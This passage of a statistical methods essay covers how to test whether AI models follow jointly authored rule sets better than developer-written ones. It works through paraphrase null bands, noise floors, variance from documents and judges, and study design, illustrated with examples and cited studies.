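Another of their results shows how an unsigned test could miss a bias. DiscrimEval is a set of scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. In 70 scenarios, changing the person from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Yet none of the 14 changes they tried in age, race and gender, including this one, was significant when compared with paraphrasing. The five measures in these tests don't distinguish a move toward "yes" from a move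 toward "no". If the paraphrases raised the log-odds as often as they lowered them, they could match the unsigned change while having almost no average effect. A signed test might then have found a bias that these tests missed.

The effects of paraphrasing do not always cancel out, however. Yang and colleagues also repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, measuring the probability that the model would deny a patient medication. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant after correction, but so were 18 of 28 comparisons between a description and its paraphrase. These were signed tests, so paraphrasing often moved the probability consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues point out that four of the five demographic effects had a significant paraphrase effect alongside them. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't replace a direct comparison,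 because two significant effects can still differ in size or direction.

### Applying the method to rule sets

Most steps have a natural counterpart in the comparison between the developer's rule set and the jointly written one.

| Step | In the bias tests | With rule sets |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted edit | Swap the patient's gender | Replace the developer's rule set with the jointly written one |
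| Paraphrase control | Reword the same share of tokens | Reword the developer's rule set |
| Fixed sentence | Mention a family member | Add a line that contains no rule |
| Paired difference | Compare the two changes for each patient | Compare the two changes for each test case |
| Positive control | Ask for the patient's gender | Reverse one rule and check that adherence to the original falls |
| Negative control | Make the patient a year older | Change the document's version number |

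The method fits best when the only difference is a line about the authors. If a researcher adds "Staff and members of the public wrote these rules together" to a rule set, a good control would be an equally long line in the same place, such as "Staff and members of the design team formatted these pages together". Bias researchers use similar controls. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same point in a sentence. Averaged over five models, the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black" but fell by 0.008 with "standing", so inserting just any word can't explain the increases. *EQUITRIAGE* includes a closer match, replacing one name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". Swapping one staff member's name for another's could likewise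 show whether names alone affect adherence.

Comparing two whole documents is harder because people who write separately share few phrases, even when they agree on the content. Turning the developer's rule set into the jointly written one could easily take as many edits as the original has tokens. At that size, matching by tokens often failed even for short medical descriptions, and only a full rewrite would come close. Even that rewrite might not resemble what another group would have written independently.

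The number of changed tokens also poorly predicts how much an edit to a rule set matters. Moving a rule to another part of a file counts as deleting and reinserting every word, but in McMillan's experiment this changed compliance by at most six points. In the AGENTS.md study, rephrasing a single line as a condition halved Claude Sonnet 5's compliance. It would make more sense to match rewordings to the rival document on features such as length, order and sentence style.

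Statistical adjustment does not solve this problem. Feldman and colleagues adjust for differences between texts using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. They found that a detailed embedding also reveals which texts received the treatment, leaving no comparable untreated texts, while a crude one misses relevant differences. They therefore remove the information about the treatment from the embedding before adjusting. This requires many texts of each kind, and the example has only two.

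The outcome measure also needs to change. JSD requires the probability of each answer, but adherence usually depends on a long response with no fixed list of alternatives, and companies often don't release the probabilities. The practical substitute is to run each case several times and have a judge decide whether each response complied. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures behaviour similarly, using a yes-or-no question about each response to calculate a rate for each prompt. Its threshold for a change is 30 percentage points, which would be too high to detect a six-point gap.

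Compliance rates from a few runs are noisy, and the noise inflates unsigned measures. If a model complies with a rule half the time, two sets of ten runs of the same text will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. An unsigned measure counts that difference as change, while signed differences average out to zero. Signed results still depend on which model judges the outputs. When *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* had a second language model rescore the same outputs, the two judges agreed on the direction of the shift in only 32 of 40 comparisons.

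The hypothesis is that models follow jointly written rules *better*, so the researcher should compare signed changes in the adherence rate rather than flip rates, which count every changed verdict. Suppose a model passes 78 of 100 test cases under the developer's rules. The jointly written set fixes six failures and causes no new ones, so six verdicts change and adherence rises to 84%. A paraphrase of the developer's set fixes eight failures and causes eight new ones, so 16 verdicts change and adherence stays at 78%. The paraphrase has the higher flip rate, although only the jointly written set improved adherence.

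A single paraphrase is not enough for that comparison. In the medical tests, every patient's description had its own paraphrase, so the quirks of individual paraphrases could average out over 100 patients. But a rule set applies to every test case, and so does any quirk in its wording. Running 1,000 more cases would give a more precise score for one paraphrase, but it would not show whether the next would score 72% or 83%, so the researcher needs several paraphrases of the whole rule set to see how widely their scores vary.

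## Calculating the band and the effect size needed to exceed it

After scoring several rewordings of the developer's rule set, the researchers can calculate a null band from the spread of scores. In the running example, ten rewordings average 78% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the jointly written set scores 84%. The *noise floor* is the size a difference must exceed to fall outside the band. It depends on whether the researchers are asking about one text, two documents or two ways of writing documents. The six-point gap exceeds some of these floors but not others.

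### The four parts of a score

The score from one run of one text is the sum of four parts:

score = process mean + document effect + wording effect + run-to-run noise

The process mean is the average adherence rate across all the rule sets that an authorship process might produce with the same intended content. The document effect is how much easier or harder one of those rule sets is to follow than the average. The wording effect is how far the adherence rate for one version of a rule set differs from the average across all its rewordings. If two processes require the same conduct, the authorship effect is the difference between their means.

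The last three parts vary by chance. Their variances are the *between-document variance* σ_D², the *wording variance* σ_W² and the run-to-run variance σ_E². If the parts are independent, the variance of a single score is σ_D² + σ_W² + σ_E².

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a larger model of this kind for AI evaluations in general, with extra terms for test cases, judges and their combinations. For one document tested with K wordings on N cases, the main terms in the variance of the average score are

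σ_C²/N + σ_W²/K + σ_CW²/(N × K),

where σ_C² comes from differences in difficulty between cases, and σ_CW² from wordings that help on some cases and hurt on others. Adding test cases shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one.

Messing uses Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, to demonstrate the problem. Three language-model judges evaluated the same matches with five prompts each, and Messing took the average over all 15 combinations as the correct value. Conventional 95% confidence intervals from a single combination did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the correct value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the wrong number.

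### Separating wording from run-to-run noise

Scores for ten rewordings would differ a little even if wording had no effect. To find out how much, the researchers run each version several times. Runs of the same text differ only through noise, so the variance among them estimates σ_E². Averaging R runs of a text reduces its noise variance to σ_E²/R. If S is the standard deviation of the K averages, then

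S² = σ_W² + σ_E²/R, so σ_W² = S² − σ_E²/R.

Suppose each version in the example gets five runs, and the runs of a single text have a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging the five runs leaves a noise variance of 4/5 = 0.8. Subtracting this from the observed variance between versions gives a wording variance of 16 − 0.8 = 15.2, or a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so nearly all the spread comes from wording. With one run per version and a run-to-run standard deviation of 3.5 points, noise would account for 12.25 of the 16, and the standard deviation due to wording would be 1.9 points.

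*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) shows that noise can be much larger than the effect of the prompt. Prompts explained 4.2% of the variance in fluency scores, while differences between responses to the same prompt explained 33.7%. A researcher who took only one response per prompt could have attributed up to 38% of the variance to prompts. For originality, prompts explained 36.4% of the variance, and differences between responses to the same prompt explained 10.6%.

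The band uses S rather than σ_W because the score of the jointly written set also contains noise. This works only if that set gets the same number of runs as each rewording. If the rule sets shape the model through training, each trained model adds its own random variation, so R has to include training runs as well.

### Why the highest and lowest scores make a poor band

The simplest band runs from the lowest of the ten scores to the highest. Like the spread in FormatSpread, it widens as researchers test more versions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected distance from lowest to highest is about 2.3 standard deviations for five rewordings, 3.1 for ten and 3.7 for twenty.

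*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) shows this growth in real data. For each test case, the researchers subtracted Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score across a set of paraphrases from its best, then averaged the differences over all cases. The average was 16.3 points with two paraphrases, 33.6 with five and 44.2 with ten. If scores were normally distributed and the average difference was 16.3 points for two paraphrases, it would be 33.7 for five and 44.6 for ten, so sample size alone explains almost all of the growth. The researchers settled on ten paraphrases because the difference levels off, but an eleventh still added 1.3 points. Sclar and colleagues likewise call their spreads over ten layouts a lower bound.

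A band that runs from lowest to highest also gives false alarms at an unplanned rate. If an eleventh text is just another rewording, it is as likely as any of the others to have the highest of the eleven scores, a chance of 1/11. It has the same chance of the lowest. In general, a new rewording falls outside the range of K earlier ones with probability

2/(K + 1),

which is 18% for ten. To bring this down to the conventional 5%, the researchers would need 39 rewordings. (If they cared only about scores above the range, 19 would do.) The advantage of this method is that it works for any shape of distribution. In the example, the highest of the ten scores would be about 84.2% on average, so whether the jointly written set's 84% fell inside the range would be close to a coin toss.

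Choosing the best of several drafts can also inflate a score. Messing calculates the advantage of reporting only the best of K versions as the expected maximum of K standard normal values multiplied by the standard deviation of the noise. For ten versions and a standard deviation of 4 points, this is 1.54 × 4 = 6.2 points. If the group that wrote the joint rule set had tried ten phrasings on the model and kept the best, while the developer kept a first draft, that alone could produce the entire six-point gap.

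### A band for one new text

A better method uses the standard deviation of the scores instead of the extremes. The gap between one new text and the average of K rewordings varies by chance for two reasons. The new text has its own wording effect and noise, with variance σ², and the average of the K rewordings has an error with variance σ²/K. The total is σ²(1 + 1/K). Because the researchers have only an estimate of σ, namely S, they use the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in small samples. The noise floor for a two-sided 5% test is

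t(K−1) × S × √(1 + 1/K).

For ten rewordings, t(9) is 2.262, so the floor is 2.262 × 4 × 1.049 = 9.5 points. The band runs from 68.5% to 87.5%, and the jointly written set's 84% is well inside it. A one-sided test for better adherence lowers the floor to 7.7 points, which is still above the six-point gap.

More rewordings of the developer's set would not change this result unless they reduced S. Even if the researchers knew the true standard deviation was 4 points, the floor would be 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 points. Comparing the new text with the developer's original wording, instead of with the average of the rewordings, raises the floor to 2.262 × 4 × √2 = 12.8 points, because both texts then have their own wording effects.

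The table shows how the range and the floor change with the number of rewordings.

| Rewordings | Expected range (standard deviations) | Chance that a new rewording falls outside the range | Noise floor for one new text if S = 4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 50% | 19.9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 40% | 14.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 33% | 12.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 18% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 9.5% | 8.6 |
| 39 | 4.3 | 5% | 8.2 |

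Four wordings can establish little, as the four styles of the coding rule in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* show. Claude Opus 5 scored 78.0%, 77.2%, 64.2% and 70.7%, which gives S = 6.4. With t(3) = 3.182, the floor is 3.182 × 6.4 × 1.118, or about 23 points, so a fifth text would have to score below 50% or above 95% to fall outside the band. For Claude Sonnet 5, S is 22.9 and the floor is about 81 points. Its four scores average 43.5%, so every possible score falls inside the band. The four texts are also not a random sample of rewordings, because the researchers chose them for their contrasting styles.

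The main weakness of a small sample is its poor estimate of the standard deviation. For four rewordings with S = 6.4, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 3.6 to 24 points. For ten rewordings with S = 4, it runs from 2.8 to 7.3 points.

A single faulty rewording can also inflate S. Suppose one of the ten versions drops an exception and scores 60%, while the other nine still average 78% with a standard deviation of 4. S rises to 6.8 and the floor to about 16 points. Messing excluded a similarly faulty prompt from a test on MMLU. The prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and the system cut off many of the answers. Marking the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

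### Recommended numbers of wordings

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which covers using language models to label business texts, recommends testing at least three paraphrases of a prompt, plus repeated sampling. Three paraphrases are enough to reveal a serious disagreement, but with S = 4 they give a noise floor of 20 points.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a procedure for finding how many versions of a test's prompts to run. They run a reference model on 100 versions and treat the mean and variance of those scores as the true values. They then draw smaller samples from the 100 and find the smallest size at which both estimates fall within 0.01 of the true values (one percentage point, for the mean) with at least 90% probability. The required number differed between models and between tests, but the number for Llama-3.1-8B was a safe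 upper limit for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheaper model can sometimes be used to choose the sample size for a more expensive one.

The number of wordings needed varies so much because it grows roughly with the square of the standard deviation across wordings. If scores are normally distributed, averaging about (1.645σ)² wordings gives a mean within one point of the true mean 90% of the time, where σ is the standard deviation in points. In Lior and colleagues' results for five models on three tests, the standard deviation across prompts ranged from under one point to about seven. The formula gives about 3 wordings for a standard deviation of 1 point, 43 for 4 points and 133 for 7 points.

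Their procedure is less useful for setting a null band, which depends on the variance. Its tolerance of 0.01 is greater than the largest variance they report, 0.0051, so an estimate of zero would pass for every model they tested and produce a band with no width.

### Averaging over rewordings of both rule sets

The one-text band has a high floor mainly because the jointly written set appears in only one wording. The researchers can lower the floor by also rewording that set ten times and comparing the two sets' averages. If both sets have S = 4, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/10) = 1.79 points. With 18 degrees of freedom, t is 2.101, so the floor is 2.101 × 1.79 = 3.8 points.

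If the averages are 78% and 84%, the gap exceeds the floor. One document is easier for the model to follow than the other, and the difference persists across rewordings. But the test does not show that committees write better rule sets than developers, because it includes only one document from each, and the same committee might write another that scores 74%.

### Rule sets as a sample

To draw a conclusion about an authorship process, the researchers have to treat the rule sets as a sample of what the process could have produced. A similar problem arises in psychology experiments on language. Suppose 50 people read ten nouns and ten verbs, and they read the nouns faster. Testing another 500 people would make it more certain that these nouns are easier than these verbs, but the reason might be that the nouns happened to be short. In 1973 Herbert Clark called generalising from such a result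 to nouns and verbs in general the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Language materials are nearly always a sample, because there are too many possible words and sentences to test them all (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008).

A fixed factor is one whose levels are the only ones of interest, such as the two authorship processes. The levels of a random factor are a sample from a larger group. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the example of a study comparing a new therapy for depression with the standard one, in which each therapist uses only one of them. If the analysis ignores differences between therapists, a few gifted ones can make the new therapy look better. In the authorship comparison, the rule sets are like the therapists and the test cases are like their patients. *Mixed models*, which contain both fixed and random factors, can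 estimate the variation from each source. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd et al., 2012) had already recommended them for experiments that use photographs of particular people to represent a racial group.

Ignoring the sampling of documents can cause very frequent false alarms. Suppose, for example, that the two processes are equally good, but documents from the same process differ with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one document per process and ten rewordings of each, the gap between the averages has a standard deviation of √(2 × (25 + 16/10)) = 7.3 points, so it will exceed the 3.8-point floor about 60% of the time, twelve times the intended rate of 5%. In simulations of language experiments, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that the false-alarm rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme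 cases.

The significance tests in the AGENTS.md study have the same weakness. They treated the programming tasks as a sample, but the study used only one sentence for each style.

To compare the processes, suppose the researchers collect six rule sets from developers and six from mixed groups, and reword each five times. A rule set's average then has variance 25 + 16/5 = 28.2. The standard error of the difference between the two processes is √(2 × 28.2/6) = 3.07 points, and t(10) is 2.228, so the floor is 6.8 points. With eight rule sets per process, the standard error falls to √(2 × 28.2/8) = 2.66 points, t(14) is 2.145, and the floor is 5.7 points. A six-point gap therefore exceeds the floor with eight rule sets per process but not with six.

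More rewordings would not have rescued the smaller design, as the table shows.

| Rule sets per process | Rewordings of each | Texts to test per process | Noise floor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 6.8 |
| 6 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 3.3 |

For the same amount of testing, thirty rule sets in one wording each give half the floor of six rule sets in five wordings each. Rewording a rule set costs almost nothing, while convening another group of citizens to write one is slow and expensive, so researchers will be tempted to add wordings even though the number of rule sets matters more.

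### Shared test cases

These calculations assume that every text is tested on the same cases. If the developer's set and the jointly written set each had their own 100 cases, the gap between 78% and 84% would have a standard error of about 5.5 points from the choice of cases alone. With shared cases, hard ones lower both scores, so their effect on the gap cancels out.

The remaining uncertainty comes from the cases on which the two texts differ. If the jointly written set fixes six failures and causes no new ones, the standard error of the six-point gap is only about 2.4 points. An exact test on those six cases gives p = 0.03, since six changes in the same direction have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶. The result is significant even though 84% is inside the one-text band, because the exact test accounts only for the choice of cases.

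Published confidence intervals often omit one source of variation in this way. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. According to Messing, these intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for differences between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

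### Scores near 0% or 100%

The band formulas work best in the middle of the scale. If the rewordings averaged 97% with the same S of 4, the band would run from 87.5% to 106.5%, which is above the possible maximum. The usual remedy is to calculate the band in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the limits back to percentages. On this scale, a move from 78% to 84% is 0.39 units, while a move from 93% to 99% is 2.0 units. It makes sense that the second move is larger, since the failure rate falls from 7% to 1%.

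In the example, a spread of 4 points around an average of 78% corresponds to about 0.23 log-odds units. The band becomes 67% to 86%, which is almost the same as before, and 84% still falls inside it. If the average were 97% with the same log-odds spread, the band would run from 95% to 98%.

Log-odds are infinite for a score of exactly 0% or 100%, but researchers can avoid this by fitting a logistic mixed model to the individual verdicts instead of the percentages. Messing's check on MMLU suggests that the choice of scale may not matter much. Prompts accounted for 6.1% of the variance on the log-odds scale and 2.7% on the ordinary scale. Differences between questions were by far the largest source of variance on both.

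Changing the scale can't recover information that the test cases don't provide. The ordinary formula gives a floor of only about 2 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, but that model almost never followed the coding rule, so its scores had no room to fall.

### Noise from the judge's own prompt

When a language model is the judge, its instructions could also have been worded differently. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five wordings of each judging prompt with five models on tasks such as rating summaries and checking answers. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.89 when a model was given the same prompt repeatedly. Across the five wordings, it fell to 0.24 or 0.40, depending on how they averaged it. People who rated similar material under the same varied instructions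 reached 0.80.

Some of these rewordings may have changed the task. For example, one paraphrase replaces "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", and a difficult but intelligible response would meet only the first standard. Human annotators rated the equivalence of the prompt pairs at 76 out of 100 on average, which leaves some room for differences in meaning. Agreement was also better on narrower questions, which many rules resemble. Kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer follows from the evidence and 0.28 for the overall quality of open-ended answers.

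The 0.89 figure came from runs with almost no randomness in the model's word choice. At a more ordinary setting, repeated runs of the same prompt had a kappa of only 0.39, so a researcher has to either keep the judge's randomness low or average several verdicts per response.

In Messing's results for a safety test, the wording of the judge's prompt explained less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score by itself, but another 12.4% came from wording affecting the judge models differently. The choice of judge model explained 43.8%. As with exam scores, changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in the total. The test used only 141 responses, most of them plainly safe.

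Part of this noise cancels out when rule sets are compared. A strict judging prompt lowers all the scores together and leaves the gap unchanged. If a prompt favours the answers produced under some rewordings, S already includes that effect. But a prompt may still favour the kind of answer that the jointly written set tends to produce, such as a longer one with more explanation, and rewording the developer's set would not reveal this bias.

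To check for it, the researchers can save the model's answers and have the judge score them again under several prompts. Suppose both rule sets have ten rewordings, and five judging prompts give gaps of 4, 9, 5, 8 and 4 points. The average gap is still 6, and the standard error from the choice of prompt is 1.05 points. Combined with the 1.79 points from wording, this raises the total standard error to √(1.79² + 1.05²) = 2.07 and the noise floor from 3.8 to about 4.3. Averaging over prompts and judges reduces the noise. In Messing's safety test, three judges with three prompts each were projected to cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A far larger design, at 120 times the cost, would gain only another 5%.

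### The chance of detecting a real effect

A study whose noise floor equals the true effect has only about 50% statistical power, because the observed gap falls below the true effect about half the time. With eight rule sets per process and a noise floor of 5.7 points, a true authorship effect of six points would go undetected in about 45% of studies.

For the usual target of 80% power, the number of rule sets needed per process is roughly

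15.7 × (σ_D² + S²/K) / Δ²,

where Δ is the true effect in points and 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². For a six-point effect the formula gives 15.7 × 28.2/36 = 12.3, and allowing for the t distribution raises this to 14. With five rewordings of each rule set, five runs and 100 test cases, the study would need 70,000 model responses, which is affordable, and 28 independently written rule sets, which is much harder to arrange. Halving the effect to three points quadruples the requirement, to about 50 rule sets per process.

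The one-text comparison is much weaker. If the jointly written document really averages six points higher across its rewordings, a single version would exceed the 9.5-point floor only about one time in four.

### Why a gap inside the band does not show equality

A gap inside the band does not show that authorship makes no difference, because a weak study can easily produce one even if authorship matters. With six rule sets per process, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point gap runs from −0.8 to 12.8 points. The data are compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the observed gap.

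To support a claim of equality, the researchers need an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and test whether the true difference is smaller. The standard method, which drug regulators use to compare generic medicines with the originals, consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is above the lower margin, and the other whether it is below the upper margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margins. The researchers must choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one wide enough to contain the interval.

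Showing that two processes are equivalent takes even more data than showing that they differ. Suppose they count as equivalent if their true gap is less than three points. With six rule sets per process, the 90% interval extends 5.6 points on each side of the observed gap, so no result could establish equivalence. The researchers would need at least 18 rule sets per process even if the observed gap were zero, and about 55 to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the processes really are equal.

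## Does a difference larger than the band show an effect of authorship?

Suppose the jointly written rule set had scored 90% instead of 84%. It would then be twelve points above the average of the developer's ten rewordings, outside the 9.5-point band for a single new text. The argument from this result to an authorship effect has four premises:

1. The ten rewordings require the same conduct as the developer's rule set.
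2. The jointly written set requires that conduct too.
3. If authorship made no difference, the jointly written set would score like one more rewording of the developer's set.
4. The jointly written set's score falls outside the band.

If all four premises are true, authorship probably affected adherence, although chance would still put one text in twenty outside the band. The test scores show whether premise 4 is true. The other three depend on how the researchers obtained the documents, and a mistake in that step can hide an authorship effect or produce a false one.

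### Whether the documents require the same conduct

Faulty rewordings usually widen the band, so a gap that still exceeds it is stronger evidence of a difference. Faults shared by all the rewordings are a more serious problem because they can lower the whole band. If a language model tends to drop exceptions when it paraphrases, every version would cause failures on the same cases. The ten rewordings might average 78% while the developer's original text scores 85%. A jointly written set that scores 90% would then look twelve points better when it is only five points better than the original. Researchers can catch this by checking whether the original scores well above its rewordings.

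A difference in content between the two authors' documents is more serious, because it can produce a gap by itself. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), models from six families proposed constitutions for AI agents, and each family produced a different mix of clauses. Some put more weight on governance, others on absolute prohibitions or on interaction with humans. Humans were rarely mentioned, and mostly in two models' proposals. Staff and citizens given the same brief will probably also write documents that differ in content.

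One remedy is to keep only the test cases on which both documents give the same verdict. This removes direct conflicts, but a rule can also influence conduct in cases it doesn't cover. Suppose only the jointly written document requires caution about medical advice. A model with that rule in its prompt might also become more cautious about legal advice, and so score better on test cases about legal advice even though both documents give the same verdict on them.

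Researchers could instead give both groups a fixed list of requirements and let them decide only how to phrase it. That makes it much more likely that the two sets of rules will have the same content, but it removes most of the reason for inviting the public. In Beltoft and colleagues' proposal, citizens would decide what the rules require, and choosing only the wording is a much weaker form of participation.

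### Whether an independent document behaves like a rewording

Premise 3 is the weakest. A rewording usually keeps much of the original, including the order of the rules, the number of examples and the choice of which rules come with reasons. People who write a rule set independently make these choices themselves. Their document might be twice as long, open with a statement of purpose and illustrate every rule. Even if authorship had no effect on adherence, such a document would probably score further from the developer's average than a rewording would.

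The paraphrase band therefore probably understates the noise. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 5 points between documents and 4 between rewordings. If the developer's team wrote a second rule set from scratch, using the same brief, its score would have more than a one-in-four chance of falling outside a band based on ten rewordings of the first, even though the same people wrote both.

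An easy improvement is to use only full rewrites, with ten writers each working from a bare list of the developer's requirements. The versions then vary in length, order and examples as well as phrasing. They may still vary too little if they reflect the same writing habits, as they almost certainly will if a single language model writes all ten.

A better solution is to have each process write several rule sets, so that the baseline is the variation between documents from the same process instead of between paraphrases. If six teams of developers produce documents that score between 70% and 91%, a jointly written set that scores 90% is unremarkable. If six developer documents all score between 75% and 80% and six jointly written ones all score between 88% and 92%, the difference is clearly more than the luck of one draft.

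The groups have to work independently for this to succeed. If one facilitator runs all six citizen panels, or all six use the same AI drafting assistant, that may make their documents more alike. The variance between them would then be too small, and the researchers would attribute to public participation an effect that came from the facilitator or the assistant.

### When authorship works through wording

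The band could also hide a real effect of authorship, because it treats differences in wording as noise, and wording may be how authors affect adherence. For example, people who have to explain their rules to strangers might write plainer sentences than specialists who write for each other.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, models followed the direct version of the coding rule more often than the conditional one. If citizen panels regularly wrote direct instructions and developers conditional ones, models could follow the panels' rules more often, even with no information about who wrote them. Participation would have caused the improvement, and a company would have a practical reason to invite the public. But if the developer's ten rewordings included some direct versions, the panel's advantage might fall inside the band, and the researchers would dismiss it.

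It helps to separate two quantities. Let Y(p, w) be the adherence rate for a rule set by process p in wording w, with the required conduct held constant, and let W(p) be the wording that process p actually produces. The *total effect* of joint authorship is the average of

Y(joint, W(joint)) − Y(developer, W(developer)).

The *effect net of wording* is the average of

Y(joint, w) − Y(developer, w),

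where w is the same in both terms. Statisticians call this second kind of quantity a controlled direct effect, because the researcher controls a variable through which the cause might work. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, estimate such effects by giving respondents information about the intermediate variable or withholding it.

A company choosing how to write its next rule set should care about the total effect of authorship, including any part that comes from wording. Someone testing whether models respond to the legitimacy of a rule's authors, or follow rules more reliably after helping to write them, needs the effect that remains after accounting for wording.

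The total effect also depends on the model. Adding a reason to the coding rule raised adherence in GPT-OSS-120B but lowered it in Claude Sonnet 5. So if panels give reasons for their rules more often than developers do, panel authorship could improve adherence in one model and reduce it in another.

### Giving both rule sets to one editor

To estimate the effect of authorship apart from wording, researchers can have the same editor, either a person or a language model, rewrite both rule sets. They first remove the authors' names. The editor then lists what each document requires and writes a new text from each list, using the same style, order of topics and kind of sentence for both. The editor repeats this several times, since any single version would have quirks. Another person then checks the edited versions against the originals on the test cases.

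Suppose the original documents average 78% and 90%, and the edited versions average 82% and 83%. The gap shrinks from twelve points to one, so eleven of those points depended on the wording and arrangement of the documents. If the edited versions instead averaged 79% and 90%, wording would explain almost none of the gap.

A gap that remained after the common editor's changes would be puzzling, though, and would not necessarily show an effect of authorship. If both documents required the same conduct and the editor had removed every difference in expression, a model that saw the edited texts only in its prompt would have no difference to respond to. The most likely explanation is that the documents required different things, or that the editor left traces of the originals, such as an extra example. For unsigned rule sets in a prompt, using a common editor mainly tests whether their content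 is equal. Authorship can have an effect apart from wording only if the rules are attributed in some way, either in the text or through training.

The house style can also hide a difference. If the editor's clear prose raises compliance with both sets to nearly 100%, there is little room for a gap. Running the comparison in two or three styles would show whether this has happened.

### Keeping the text and changing the named author

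A sceptic might object that the band is unnecessary, because researchers could use one rule set throughout and change only a line naming its authors. Some prompts would credit the developer's staff, and others would credit staff and members of the public. A difference in adherence could not then come from the content or phrasing of the rules, and the researchers wouldn't need to convene any citizens.

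Wang and Koch (2026) come close to this design in *Beyond Sycophancy*, but they study moral opinions rather than rule sets. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded each model's preferred answer on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a different answer, which they attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted a model as committed to the planted answer if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original choice.

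GPT-4o committed to 91% of the answers that the prompt described as its own, 44% of those attributed to the user and 17% of those attributed to another AI. The effect was much weaker in the five newer models, but each still committed to answers described as its own more often than to those attributed to another AI, by 5 to 27 percentage points. The content was the same throughout, so attribution can affect a language model's choices.

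Naming an author can affect the judge too. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when the prompt named no source, but the agreement broke down when the prompt attributed a statement to another language model or to a person of a particular nationality. In an experiment with rule sets, the judge should therefore never see the line about the authors. Otherwise the researchers might mistake an effect on the judge's verdicts for an effect on the tested model's behavior.

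This design does not eliminate the wording problem, because the author line is itself an edit. Wang and Koch's original sentence began "Note that your previous answer was". Using four models and 20 of the dilemmas, they tested versions without "Note that", without "your" and without either. With the models pooled, removing "your" significantly lowered commitment, but removing only "Note that" did not. They conclude that the effect depends on "your".

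GPT-4o was an exception to the pooled result. It committed in 81% of trials with the full sentence, 13% without "your" and 24% without "Note that". Removing "Note that", which gives no information about the source, therefore made a difference of 56 points. The effect in Qwen3.7-Max depended only on "your", and two versions of GPT-5.4 hardly changed.

Researchers who vary the author line therefore need several wordings of it, along with placebo sentences of similar length in the same position. This is the same comparison with paraphrases, applied to a sentence instead of a document. The smaller edit will probably produce less noise, but GPT-4o's results show that this isn't guaranteed.

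Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only the effect of a claim about authorship. A model with no other information would respond the same way to a false claim as to a true one. If the claim alone raised adherence by six points, a company could get that increase by adding a sentence, even if it had consulted no one.

### What else an author line implies

Naming the authors also suggests other things that could affect compliance. A model might treat "Staff and members of the public wrote these rules together" as evidence that the rules are recent, that the company faces public scrutiny or that somebody will enforce them. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing prompts, the heading "Regulatory context (added by Legal)" introduced the state regulation. The heading names a source, but it also suggests that lawyers consider the regulation binding.

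Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, analyse the same difficulty in research on people. Two versions of a survey are *information equivalent* if they lead to the same beliefs about everything except the feature that the researcher wants to study. If B(z) stands for a respondent's beliefs about the background of a scenario under version z, the condition is

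B(1) = B(0).

Randomly assigning the versions makes the groups of respondents comparable, but it does not guarantee information equivalence, because the text can still change several beliefs at once. Without that equivalence, the measured effect may not resemble the effect of the feature itself, and it could even have the opposite sign.

Dafoe and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some versions said the country was a democracy and others said it was not. The researchers asked respondents whether they would support an attack, and also asked about ten background characteristics of the country, such as its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. These were placebo questions, so the answers should have been the same in both groups. In the basic version, the groups differed on all ten. Respondents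 who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian country allied with the United States.

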